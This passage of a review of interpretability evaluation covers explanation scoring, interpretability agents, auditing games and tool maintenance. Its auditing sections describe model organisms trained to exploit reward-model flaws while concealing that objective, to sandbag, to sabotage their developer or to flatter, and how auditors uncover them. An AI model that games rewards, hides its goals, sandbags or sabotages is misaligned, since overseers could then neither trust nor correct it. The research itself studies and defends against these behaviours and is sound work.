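Random guessing would score 0.5. The two false alarms might both be excerpts about pigs. If the inactive excerpts were instead chosen at random, they would rarely mention pigs, so the same explanation would probably score 0.95 and nobody would notice that it is wrong about pigs.

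An explanation can score highly and still be a poor description of when a feature is active, because most features are rarely active. According to Paulo and colleagues, activating excerpts make up less than 0.01% of the total. An explanation that fits 90% of active excerpts and 1% of inactive ones would have a balanced accuracy of 0.945. If 100 excerpts in a million were active, it would fit 90 of them and about 10,000 inactive ones.

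Fuzzing tests individual tokens. The scorer is given excerpts with some tokens marked and outputs whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. If a feature is active on "bank" only in texts about rivers, the explanation "the word bank" could do well on fuzzing, since every token where the feature is active is "bank". Detection would expose the mistake if the inactive excerpts included some that use "bank" in texts about money. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both. They also asked people to rate explanations of 81 features. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings (0.69), ahead of simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

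These three scores depend on where a feature is active, and not on what it does to the model's output. Intervention scoring tests the effect on the output. The researcher steers the model with the feature while it writes, and measures whether the resulting text makes the explanation $z$ more probable to the scorer:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

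If steering always doubled the explanation's probability, the score would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Very strong steering can make any feature look easy to explain by forcing the model to repeat a few words, so comparisons have to use the same steering strength. One feature in Gemma 2 9B scored only 0.6 on detection because the texts that activated it had no simple pattern, but steering with it had an easily described effect: the model wrote words about reputation.

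### Scoring well without the explanation

A scorer should need the explanation to get the right answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a scorer can get them without the explanation on much of the public test data, because the program that builds the excerpts leaves clues in them.

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 small contain 20 active and five inactive excerpts per feature. In an active excerpt, the program marks tokens with at least 30% of the excerpt's highest activation. In an inactive one, it marks random tokens. Their number is the average number of tokens on which the feature is active in the active excerpts, rounded up. Suppose the feature has activations of 10, 2 and 1 in every active excerpt. Only the first token gets a mark, but all three count toward the average, so every inactive excerpt gets three marks. In the stored tests,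 inactive excerpts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

Chen tested a rule that answers "no" whenever an excerpt has exactly $n$ marks. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 stored runs on 500 features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that Neuronpedia had used as scorers. The rule has to be given $n$, but a version that used only the marks in each run scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models. Chen had only 27 runs on Gemma, too few to show whether this second version was better.

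Other data had different clues. The current version of Delphi marks the same position in every inactive excerpt, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. OpenAI's simulation data lists the five most strongly activating passages first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gave a correlation of 0.227, higher than the 0.160 from GPT-4's simulations. SAEBench's detection test shows no marks, so counting them can't help there.

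The clues do not show that the language models used them. If the models had been counting marks, they should have scored about 0.97, not 0.84. Chen also rebuilt the tests so that active and inactive excerpts had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001. The evidence is less reassuring for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when their central token was unmarked. Chen couldn't rescore it because Google had retired the model.

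A published fuzzing score of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good, since a rule that doesn't use the explanation can score higher. Comparisons between scores on the same kind of test seem safer. Paulo and colleagues had reported that a larger Gemma Scope dictionary scored 0.03 higher than a smaller one, and removing the clues barely changed the gap. Chen also found no sign that the clues changed the ranking of 49 features. But this ranking test failed to detect a clue that Chen had planted in half the features, so it could easily have missed a real problem.

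Excerpt length also affects simulation scores. With Jev, a commercial model, as the scorer, scores were 0.084 higher on 17-token excerpts than on 64-token ones. Two papers that use different lengths could easily report a gap of that size between equally good explanations.

### How much the pipeline changes the score

In a second critique, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, kept the features fixed and changed the pipeline. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment from SAEs for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied the text collection (four), the random draw of ten excerpts (five), the explainer (two) and the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases). They also compared three SAE designs. These are the percentages of the variance in scores that they attributed to each source for Pythia:

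| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Text collection | 38 | 60 | 48 |
| Draw of excerpts | 50 | 20 | 11 |
| Explainer | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| Wording | 4 | 8 | 29 |
| SAE design | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives somewhat different figures, but SAE design is a minor source in both. In the appendix, the largest share for SAE design is 15%, for detection on Apertus.

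Some of the variation from the text collection may be legitimate, because a feature for legal language should behave differently on computer code. A random draw of excerpts has no such excuse. To measure the effect of the draw, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between features, rather than between repeated scores of the same feature. For detection on Pythia, the ICC across draws was 0.18. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring in another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher who picks the "most interpretable" features from one run is therefore choosing almost at random.

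For one feature, the explainer wrote nearly identical explanations in all five draws, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, so the excerpts must have caused the difference.

Part of the problem is that the tests were small. In the mammal example, 20 excerpts give a standard error of about 0.08. Paulo and colleagues used 200 excerpts per feature when they compared ways of writing explanations, which would reduce the error to about 0.025. The two studies seem to disagree about fuzzing. Its scores agreed best with human ratings in the first study, but in the second their ICC across paraphrases was only 0.24 on Pythia, so an explanation often got a different score when it was reworded. Larger tests might narrow this disagreement.

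Averages over many features are more stable than scores for single features, at least for detection. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, but the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Independent errors in 239 features would mostly cancel, moving the average by only about 0.02, so something that affected all the features at once must have changed between draws. Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable in most conditions, but the simulation scores on Pythia are a large exception.

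If two papers used different texts, excerpts or explainers, readers can't attribute a difference in scores to the papers' SAEs. Comparing averages within one fixed pipeline is much more reliable, as Chanin's repeated SAEBench runs showed.

### Agents that run the whole analysis

An agent can choose experiments, read the results and revise its explanation, whereas Delphi's explainer can't test its guess on a new prompt. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports that this improves on explanations written in one attempt. A LessWrong post, *automating interpretability with agents 2*, found no such gain. Its agent scored 82%, compared with 84% for Delphi and 58% for human experts. The post suggests that poor SAE features may limit all three, but this wouldn't explain why the experts did so much worse than Delphi.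 The scoring may favour the way language models write explanations.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* tested agents on circuits instead of single features. The team took six published circuits, including the one for the apple task, and told an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 which heads and MLPs each contained. The agent had to work out what each component did. It could patch activations, inspect attention and apply the logit lens, and it used an average of 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar functions. For comparison, a one-shot system received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanations without running more experiments.

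GPT-5 judged each explanation by matching it to one of the descriptions in the original paper. Both systems did fairly well, and the agent was no better overall than the one-shot system. Matching is easier for some circuits than for others, because the number of groups varies. One circuit has only two groups, so a random match would be right half the time, while another has seven.

The published descriptions used for grading can be unreliable. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label. When the team checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. Whether that is enough for the label is partly a matter of convention, but the judge would mark the agent wrong for disagreeing with it.

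The agent may also have memorised some of the answers beforehand. Like GPT-5, Claude could describe the apple task's circuit from memory. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and usually didn't use the original paper's terms, so its explanations alone would not have revealed that it could recall the circuit. For another circuit, it didn't recall the paper but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one.

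To test whether Claude was using the evidence, the team mixed the apple task's experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the results were shuffled, which wouldn't happen if Claude were working purely from memory. Below that level, accuracy hardly fell, perhaps because Claude filled gaps from memory or because the unshuffled results were enough.

The team also proposed a test that needs no human descriptions. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The team exchanged the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ) and, separately, those that determine what it copies (OV). The distance between two heads combines the resulting changes in the model's next-token probabilities, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD):

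$$d(h_1,h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The silhouette score measures how close heads are to others in their group and how far they are from the rest. If a head's average distance is $a$ to the other heads in its group and $b$ to those in the nearest other group, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. For example, $a=0.2$ and $b=0.5$ give a score of 0.6. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own.

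| Average silhouette score | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Apple task, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Apple task, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to match the published ones more closely, but on Pythia there was almost no relationship. The test is useful for choosing between several runs of an agent, but it evaluates only the grouping, so an agent could put all the name mover heads together, describe them as punctuation detectors and still get a perfect score.

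### Repairs available now

The easiest fix is to report two controls with every score, namely the best result from a rule that ignores the explanation and the scorer's result when given another feature's explanation. Chen did this on new excerpts cut at random positions. Jev's correlation was 0.331 when given the right explanation and 0.013 when given a wrong one, so the explanation clearly mattered. These controls can't rule out a clue that nobody thought to test. They also don't solve the problem that SAEs for a model with random weights score nearly as well.

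Using a fixed pipeline makes scores comparable, but only if papers specify it exactly. Naming Delphi isn't enough, because there are several versions of the code. The original paper's code is in a separate legacy branch, according to Delphi's package page, *Automated Interpretability*, and Neuronpedia runs a modified copy of Delphi's predecessor. Scores also still depend on the pipeline's arbitrary choices, such as the choice of text, so a dictionary that scores higher than another on web text might score lower on code.

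Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating the scoring with several draws and reporting the variation. They suggest requiring an intraclass correlation (ICC) of at least 0.5 and an overlap in top features at least twice what chance would give. None of the scores they tested reached that ICC across draws. But repeating the scoring can't reveal a clue that is present in every draw, and a scorer that counted marks might look very consistent.

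A more standard vocabulary could reduce the variation in scores caused by wording. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free-text descriptions of features with a structured language, which they found equally accurate and more consistent. A structured language would probably help fuzzing most, because wording had little effect on the other scores for Pythia. The choice of texts and excerpts would still affect the scores.

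The most direct fix for agents is to test them on circuits that no paper has described, but someone then has to establish a reliable answer for each circuit. Audits of models with planted behaviour avoid this problem because the developers know what they trained the model to do.

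## Testing tools on models with planted or withheld behaviour

An auditing game tests whether a tool helps people learn something about a whole model. Developers train a model to behave in a certain way, and investigators try to work out the behaviour without being told what it is. The developers can then score the investigators and repeat the test with a different tool.

### The 2025 auditing game

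Most later games follow one that Anthropic ran in 2025. Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that grade answers during training. The flaws came from fictional research documents and included favouring recipes that contained chocolate and answers that recommended films. Anthropic also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

Four teams with different kinds of access investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). But four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and no team can repeat the test once it knows the objective.

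Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs, and combining the findings of many agents run in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to success. However, Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, and warns that the results may be unrepresentative.

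Anthropic's original model isn't public. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. Two unusual prompting methods revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's model, but almost nothing in the replication.

A published SAE for the ordinary Llama model looked more promising. One of its features was active where the new model exploited a flaw, for example by recommending a film or adding needless decimal places. But in ordinary Llama, this feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so an auditor reading its label might not have thought of reward models. Researchers who already had the list of flaws could also recognise the pattern more easily. Sheshadri and colleagues say they ran no game with this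 model and don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

### How AuditBench plants behaviour and scores an agent

AuditBench has 56 models, also based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only with a particular topic or user. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

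The developers planted each behaviour in two ways. One was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 fictional documents that describe a model with the behaviour. From each version they then made two models trained not to admit the behaviour, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with a stronger method called KTO. With 14 behaviours, this gives 56 models.

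The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It can always talk to the target model, and in each experiment it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language-model judge decides whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target model, or 896 times per tool.

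Allowing ten guesses makes the test easier, since an agent might list several of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, without investigating. This affects the absolute scores more than comparisons between tools. AuditBench also doesn't penalise an agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right, and every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so it can't show how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a planted behaviour in a normal model.

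Other games do include normal models. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues' *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), a person working with an agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two normal ones. This test was easier because the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behaviour.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* used models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. Training on a single correct demonstration restored their full performance every time. But it sometimes improved the normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

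### Interpretability tools against ordinary questions

These are the success rates across all 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues report for several of the tools:

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success (%) |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5 |
| Raw text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0 |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2 |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with automatic prompts | 51.6 |
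| The same three tools without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0 |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9 |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Each tool has a second model write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, and the agent receives all the answers.

The benchmark includes five interpretability tools: two kinds of steering, SAE features, the logit lens, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. With the milder concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, while the rate stayed at about 34% on matching models trained on conversations. With the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones.

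Across all four groups, the gains and losses roughly cancel, but honesty steering accounts for much of the losses. The other four tools average about 3 points above ordinary conversation, still far below the best tools, which gained 16 to 22 points.

The comparison is not quite even, because the SAE, logit-lens and oracle tools returned results only for 50 fixed, generic prompts. The agent couldn't use them to examine a suspicious conversation, but it could give the automatic prompt writer a hint and get up to 100 new samples. AuditBench is therefore good evidence that these versions of the interpretability tools were worse than large-scale questioning, but weaker evidence about what an auditor could do with full access to activations.

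In the comments on the LessWrong version of *AuditBench*, one reader said the results were meaningful evidence against this use of interpretability. Another agreed about the current methods but thought much better ones might exist.

### Why a tool can work alone but not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent. They gave its outputs to a judge with a description of the hidden behaviour and asked whether each output pointed to it. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

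Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because a clue is much easier to recognise when you know the answer. On a model that cheats at programming by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. A judge given the answer can easily see the connection. The agent had to guess that the model was cheating, but it asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead.

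Agents also neglected useful tools, never using plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Automatic prompting helped because one call produced many varied examples, even when the agent had no good idea of what to try.

A noisy tool can also distract agents from a strategy that was working. Honesty-steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and agents followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries.

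When an SAE did help, the agent still relied mostly on asking questions. With document-trained models that are sceptical of AI regulation, under the milder concealment training, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. It got the topic of AI governance from the features, then questioned the model about it until the bias showed. The SAE was therefore useful for generating a hypothesis, but other tools worked better in this case. The agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with either of two automatic prompting tools.

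Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. That seems likely where the gap comes from neglected tools or poor prompts, and Haiku 4.5 is no longer a strong agent. A better agent would help less where a tool's output doesn't contain the answer.

### Is planted behaviour realistic?

Planted behaviour could be easier to find than behaviour that arises in ordinary training, because brief training on one subject can leave traces of that subject throughout a model. One model in AuditBench favours Anthropic staff. When the agent used a tool that had this model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The tool worked because it brought out the training examples, and a behaviour with more diffuse origins might have no such examples.

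The planted behaviour could also be harder to find, since the developers trained these models not to admit it. The planting may also have partly failed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models, using ordinary Qwen3-14B as the control. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the control. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all 56 Llama models showed their behaviours more than ordinary Llama did, but that is a less demanding test. If a model rarely shows its behaviour, a tool's failure to find it is weak evidence against the tool.

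Planting a behaviour can have side effects too. In the first version of AuditBench, 20.3% of the audit transcripts contained answers in which the model went on to write the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to faulty data in the stronger concealment training, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. The results above come from the repeated experiments.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, the error appeared in 1 of 30. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received the original conversation and a proposed change like this one, and had to predict whether the change would affect the behaviour.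 A change counted as a true cause if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false one if it moved it by at most 15.

The agent could also use SAE features, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on parts of the conversation it chose. None of the three improved its predictions for either Gemma or Qwen3-8B, although all had helped in earlier auditing games. Two other companies' models did no better as the agent, and an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings didn't help, so a weak agent probably isn't the main reason the tools failed to improve predictions.

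The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Among the changes that affected the behaviour, the NLA stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. In an auditing game, an investigator can look for a concept that is active but absent from the conversation, but the cause of the random-number error was in the conversation, among many things that weren't the cause.

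This is a serious problem for generalising from AuditBench to ordinary models, but the two tests also differ in ways other than the origin of the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave the agent a hypothesis to judge, whereas an auditor has to think of one. They also excluded steering and activation patching, because an intervention could amount to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict.

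They also examined hypothesis generation, using four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, including the Claude model that answered English prompts in Russian. Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the NLA was necessary, though it may still have helped researchers decide which of several possible causes to check first.

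Anthropic accepts that artificial behaviours may be unrepresentative, but argues that planting them provides a known answer, without which nobody could measure what an auditor missed. Sheshadri and colleagues vary how they train AuditBench's models because nobody knows which version most resembles a future model. This protects against tools that work on only one kind of planted model, but all of AuditBench's models still come from narrow fine-tuning. *Auditing games for sandbagging* acknowledges that some of the game's models probably weren't different enough from normal models that hadn't shown their full ability.

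Better ways of planting behaviour might improve these tests. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that measures of a planted model's realism correlate with how easily tools can audit it, and recommends training for realism as well as for the planted behaviour. But these measures are only proxies, and the paper warns that developers could optimise for them without making the models more realistic.

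### The AIMO Interpretability Challenge

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenge that withholds information about whether a model that answers a mathematics problem correctly still does so after small changes to the problem. This behaviour results from ordinary training and is not planted. The models are leading entries from the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a contest for AI systems.

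Suppose a problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for another length. The organisers write a short program that computes the answer from the sides, so they can generate new versions and still know the right answers. They can also reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant information or introduce typos. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one triangle problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording.

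Entrants submit a program that receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly and a type of change. The program outputs 1 if the model's success is robust to that change and 0 if it isn't. It can use the model's weights, activations, token probabilities and "any other black-box statistics". It runs on the organisers' servers without internet access, for up to an hour per problem on eight GPUs. Teams could also apply for up to 10,000 GPU-hours to develop their methods. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

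The score is the percentage of correct predictions on a hidden test set. The organisers planned 150 training problems and 30 test problems with at least eight models, or about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. With 240 cases, the standard error of a score near 70% is about 3 percentage points. The real uncertainty is larger because the cases come from only 30 problems, so a lead of two or three points would be very weak evidence that one entry is better than another.

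The paper defines robustness in two different ways. Its text requires a correct answer on all the changed versions, but its formula requires only that the model doesn't fail on most of them. A model that fails four versions out of ten is therefore fragile according to the text but robust according to the formula. The organisers intend to leave out unclear cases, which should make the difference matter less.

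On a sample of problems with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The margins of error were wide (about 8 and 10 points), so the probe may be hardly better than chance. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge's organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, and its website lists a workshop on 11 December. No results seem to be public yet.

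An entrant could score highly without explaining anything. The validation data covers every type of model in the test set, so a program could learn which models are generally robust and recognise them without examining how they solved the problem. The organisers plan to report accuracy for each model separately, which should help expose this. The published rules also seem to let a program reword the problem, run the model on the new versions and count the errors, which could be an excellent way to choose a reliable model but involves no interpretability.

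Štefánik and colleagues assume that a model's behaviour on the original problem usually won't be enough to predict robustness, and argue that proof to the contrary would itself be valuable. That is a reasonable defence of the challenge as a test of prediction. They also recognise the risk of overclaiming about interpretability, and address it with a private test set, rules against overfitting and public evaluations. These measures make it harder to get a high score by luck, but they don't test why a method works. Entrants must submit a short technical report, but it doesn't count toward the score. A direct test would require entrants to name the part of the model that makes an answer fragile and predict what happens when the organisers patch it.

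## Who uses the tools and who keeps them working

Many people learned interpretability on TransformerLens, often through ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), a training programme for people who want to work in AI safety. Callum McDougall wrote ARENA's interpretability exercises around the library. Students code GPT-2 from scratch, learn TransformerLens by studying simple attention patterns, and then replicate the analysis of the apple task. The exercises come with solutions and working code that students can build on if they go on to do research.

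According to *How ARENA course material gets made*, a later set of exercises had the secondary goal of introducing students to NNsight, a rival library.

Compatibility with Hugging Face also helps a library spread, because researchers want to study the models that other people download. Packages built on a library help it spread too, because their users install it without necessarily choosing it. Anyone who installs *MURANO* or Interpreto, a library from a French research institute, also installs NNsight.

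### What the usage figures show

DepScope's *transformer_lens* (2026) lists 19,775 weekly downloads for TransformerLens on 17 April 2026. NDIF's NNsight had 6,807 a week in March 2026, roughly ten times its rate in mid-2024, when it had 2,970 downloads in a month.

These figures count downloads rather than users. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, the public data has one entry per download. An automated test that reinstalls a library after every code change adds an entry each time, while a laboratory that installs it once on a shared machine adds only one. Some organisations keep complete copies of the Python package index, called mirrors. According to PyPI Stats, downloads from mirrors jump on the day of a new release, and 17 April was the day TransformerLens 3.0 came out. If DepScope includes mirrors, its figure may be unusually high.

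Download counts also differ between services. *PyPI in the face* warns that Pepy, the service behind the download total on TransformerLens's own page, gives higher numbers than PyPI Stats. The counts therefore don't show that TransformerLens has three times as many users as NNsight. The tenfold rise is more convincing, because a difference in counting methods is unlikely to explain all of it.

The number of repositories that depend on a library is a better sign that people have built something with it. In 2025, a supporter of TransformerLens counted over 500 public repositories that relied on it, including some from Meta, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. This count includes abandoned projects and leaves out private code, which is probably a large omission for a tool that companies use internally.

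Figures for papers are weaker evidence of use. NDIF reports more than 1,000 research citations and users at over 100 universities and laboratories, but it dates neither number, and a paper can cite a tool without using it. The research gallery on TransformerLens's page lists eight works, all from 2023, so it doesn't show current use.

### TransformerLens and its maintainers

Nanda wrote TransformerLens, and Joseph Bloom then took over maintaining it. In March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to take over, and Meyer began part-time in April. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer reports merging about 30 pull requests (proposed code changes) from around 20 people in the first month. Many of the requests had been waiting for some time.

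Meyer also found that earlier releases had broken users' code without the change in version number that normally warns of this. A project written for version 1.0 might not run on 1.17. From version 2.0 on, only a new major version could remove anything. Meyer also wanted contributors to show that a new model's logits matched Hugging Face's, and the test suite in version 3 checks this.

One part-time maintainer couldn't clear the whole backlog. Meyer planned to sort through the reported issues within a month, but Ecosyste.ms listed 78 open issues in May 2024, and Snyk's *transformer-lens* page listed 84 in September, along with 18 open pull requests.

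In 2025, Meyer appealed for money on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Meyer asked for $10,000 for two months of Meyer's work on what became TransformerBridge, and $3,000 for a contributor Meyer was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have kept Meyer managing the library for the rest of the year. Nanda, who had suggested the appeal, paid for two months and declared a conflict of interest because several of Nanda's projects would benefit. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of the year.

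The request works out at $60,000 a year. For the two months it covers, that is about $20 for each public repository that depends on the library. Organisations with far larger budgets used the library, but each could use it without paying and probably had good reason to expect that somebody else would maintain it.

Meyer then needed to step back, and Larson, another software engineer, became the primary maintainer in February 2026 and finished version 3.0. Larson had learned about TransformerLens from Meyer, a former colleague, so both recent handovers began with a personal contact. They went well, and it is reassuring that the library's biggest redesign was completed despite a change of maintainer halfway through. But no institution was responsible for finding a successor, and Larson didn't say in the announcement who, if anyone, now pays for the work.

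### Other ways to pay for the work

NDIF receives money from the US National Science Foundation. This suits a service with large fixed costs, because a shared copy of a 405-billion-parameter model needs hardware and staff for years, whereas a donor can pay a maintainer for just two months. *MURANO* also depends on public money, but its grants from the German federal government and the state of Hesse support its developers' university group and research centre rather than upkeep of the library specifically.

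The UK AI Security Institute publishes vLLM-Lens and can use it in its own evaluations, so it has a practical reason to keep the plug-in working. The institute's needs also shape what the plug-in can do. *vLLM-lens* says that the developers will add features as they find more uses for them, so a researcher whose experiment needs support for attention heads may have to wait.

Neuronpedia, a nonprofit platform, has published its code but still has to maintain it and pay to host its website and models. AI laboratories can pay to train components that nobody else could afford to, such as Gemma Scope, without promising to support the software that comes with them. Anthropic, for example, doesn't maintain HeadVis.

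Companies can also sell products built on free libraries. For example, the package *glassbox-mech-interp* uses TransformerLens and adds tools for compliance with the EU's AI Act, under a more restrictive licence than the rest of its code. Download counts can be uneven. PyPI Stats recorded 820 downloads of the package in a month, including 426 in the last week but only 21 on the last day.

*INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) lists authors from public research institutes and from companies including Thales Avionics.

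TransformerLens seems the most vulnerable of these projects, because so much other work depends on it and its funding has been the least secure. Paying one or two maintainers for a few years would cost very little compared with the research that uses the library.

### The code between libraries

Most interpretability libraries cover only part of an experiment. A researcher might record activations with NNsight, load an SAE with SAELens and score explanations of its features with Delphi. Each library has its own names and data formats, so the researcher has to write code to connect them. Often nobody else has checked this code, and an error in it can give two groups different results even when they use the same three libraries.

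Circuit research has the same problem. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report that each paper's method comes in its own repository, with its own file format and its own choice of what replaces the parts of the model outside the circuit. The choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of two methods, so scores from different repositories often aren't comparable.

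CircuitKIT, a library from the company Lexsi Labs, saves every method's results in the same file format. Each file records the task, the model, the method, its settings and a score for each component. The library includes 13 ways of finding circuits, six checks of a circuit's quality and seven ways of using one, such as deleting the least important parts of a model. If these came from separate repositories, connecting every method to every check and use would take $13 \times (6 + 7) = 169$ pieces of code. With a common format, each method, check and use needs only one connection, or 26 in total. However, seven of the 13 methods have so far passed tests only on GPT-2 and the apple task.

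The common format also makes it easy to use a circuit for a purpose it wasn't designed for. Seth and colleagues used scores from different methods to choose which 30% of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to remove, then tested the model on yes-or-no questions. It kept 98.6% of its original accuracy with scores from one circuit method, but only 57.1% with scores from integrated gradients, barely more than the 51.9% it kept after random removal. Integrated gradients had done best overall in MIB's circuit track. The result comes from one model, one task and one random seed, but it is a good reason not to treat a high faithfulness score as evidence that the rest of a model is safe to delete.

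*MURANO* connects a wider range of operations. A researcher lists steps such as recording activations, patching them or training a probe, and each step declares its inputs and outputs. The toolkit uses a common address format for components. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query vector of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token. Before each step, *MURANO* checks that the required inputs exist and have the declared types. It doesn't check that a step's output matches its declared type, so some mistakes appear only when a later step uses the result.

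*MURANO* tests the toolkit by reproducing parts of two published studies, starting with the apple task. The second study, by Marks and Tegmark, used difference of means to find a direction in LLaMA-2-13B that separates true statements from false ones. Adding this direction while the model reads a false statement should make it more likely to call the statement true. The edit's score is the proportion of the original gap between true and false statements that it closes.

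| Finding | Original study | *MURANO* |
|---|---|---|
| Apple task: name mover heads | Three heads | The same three have the strongest effects |
| Apple task: heads that work against the answer | Two heads | The same two have the strongest opposite effects |
| Apple task: earlier heads guide the name movers' attention | Yes | Confirmed for two of the three |
| Truth direction added to false statements | 0.85 | 0.88 |
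| Truth direction subtracted from true statements | 0.97 | 0.98 |

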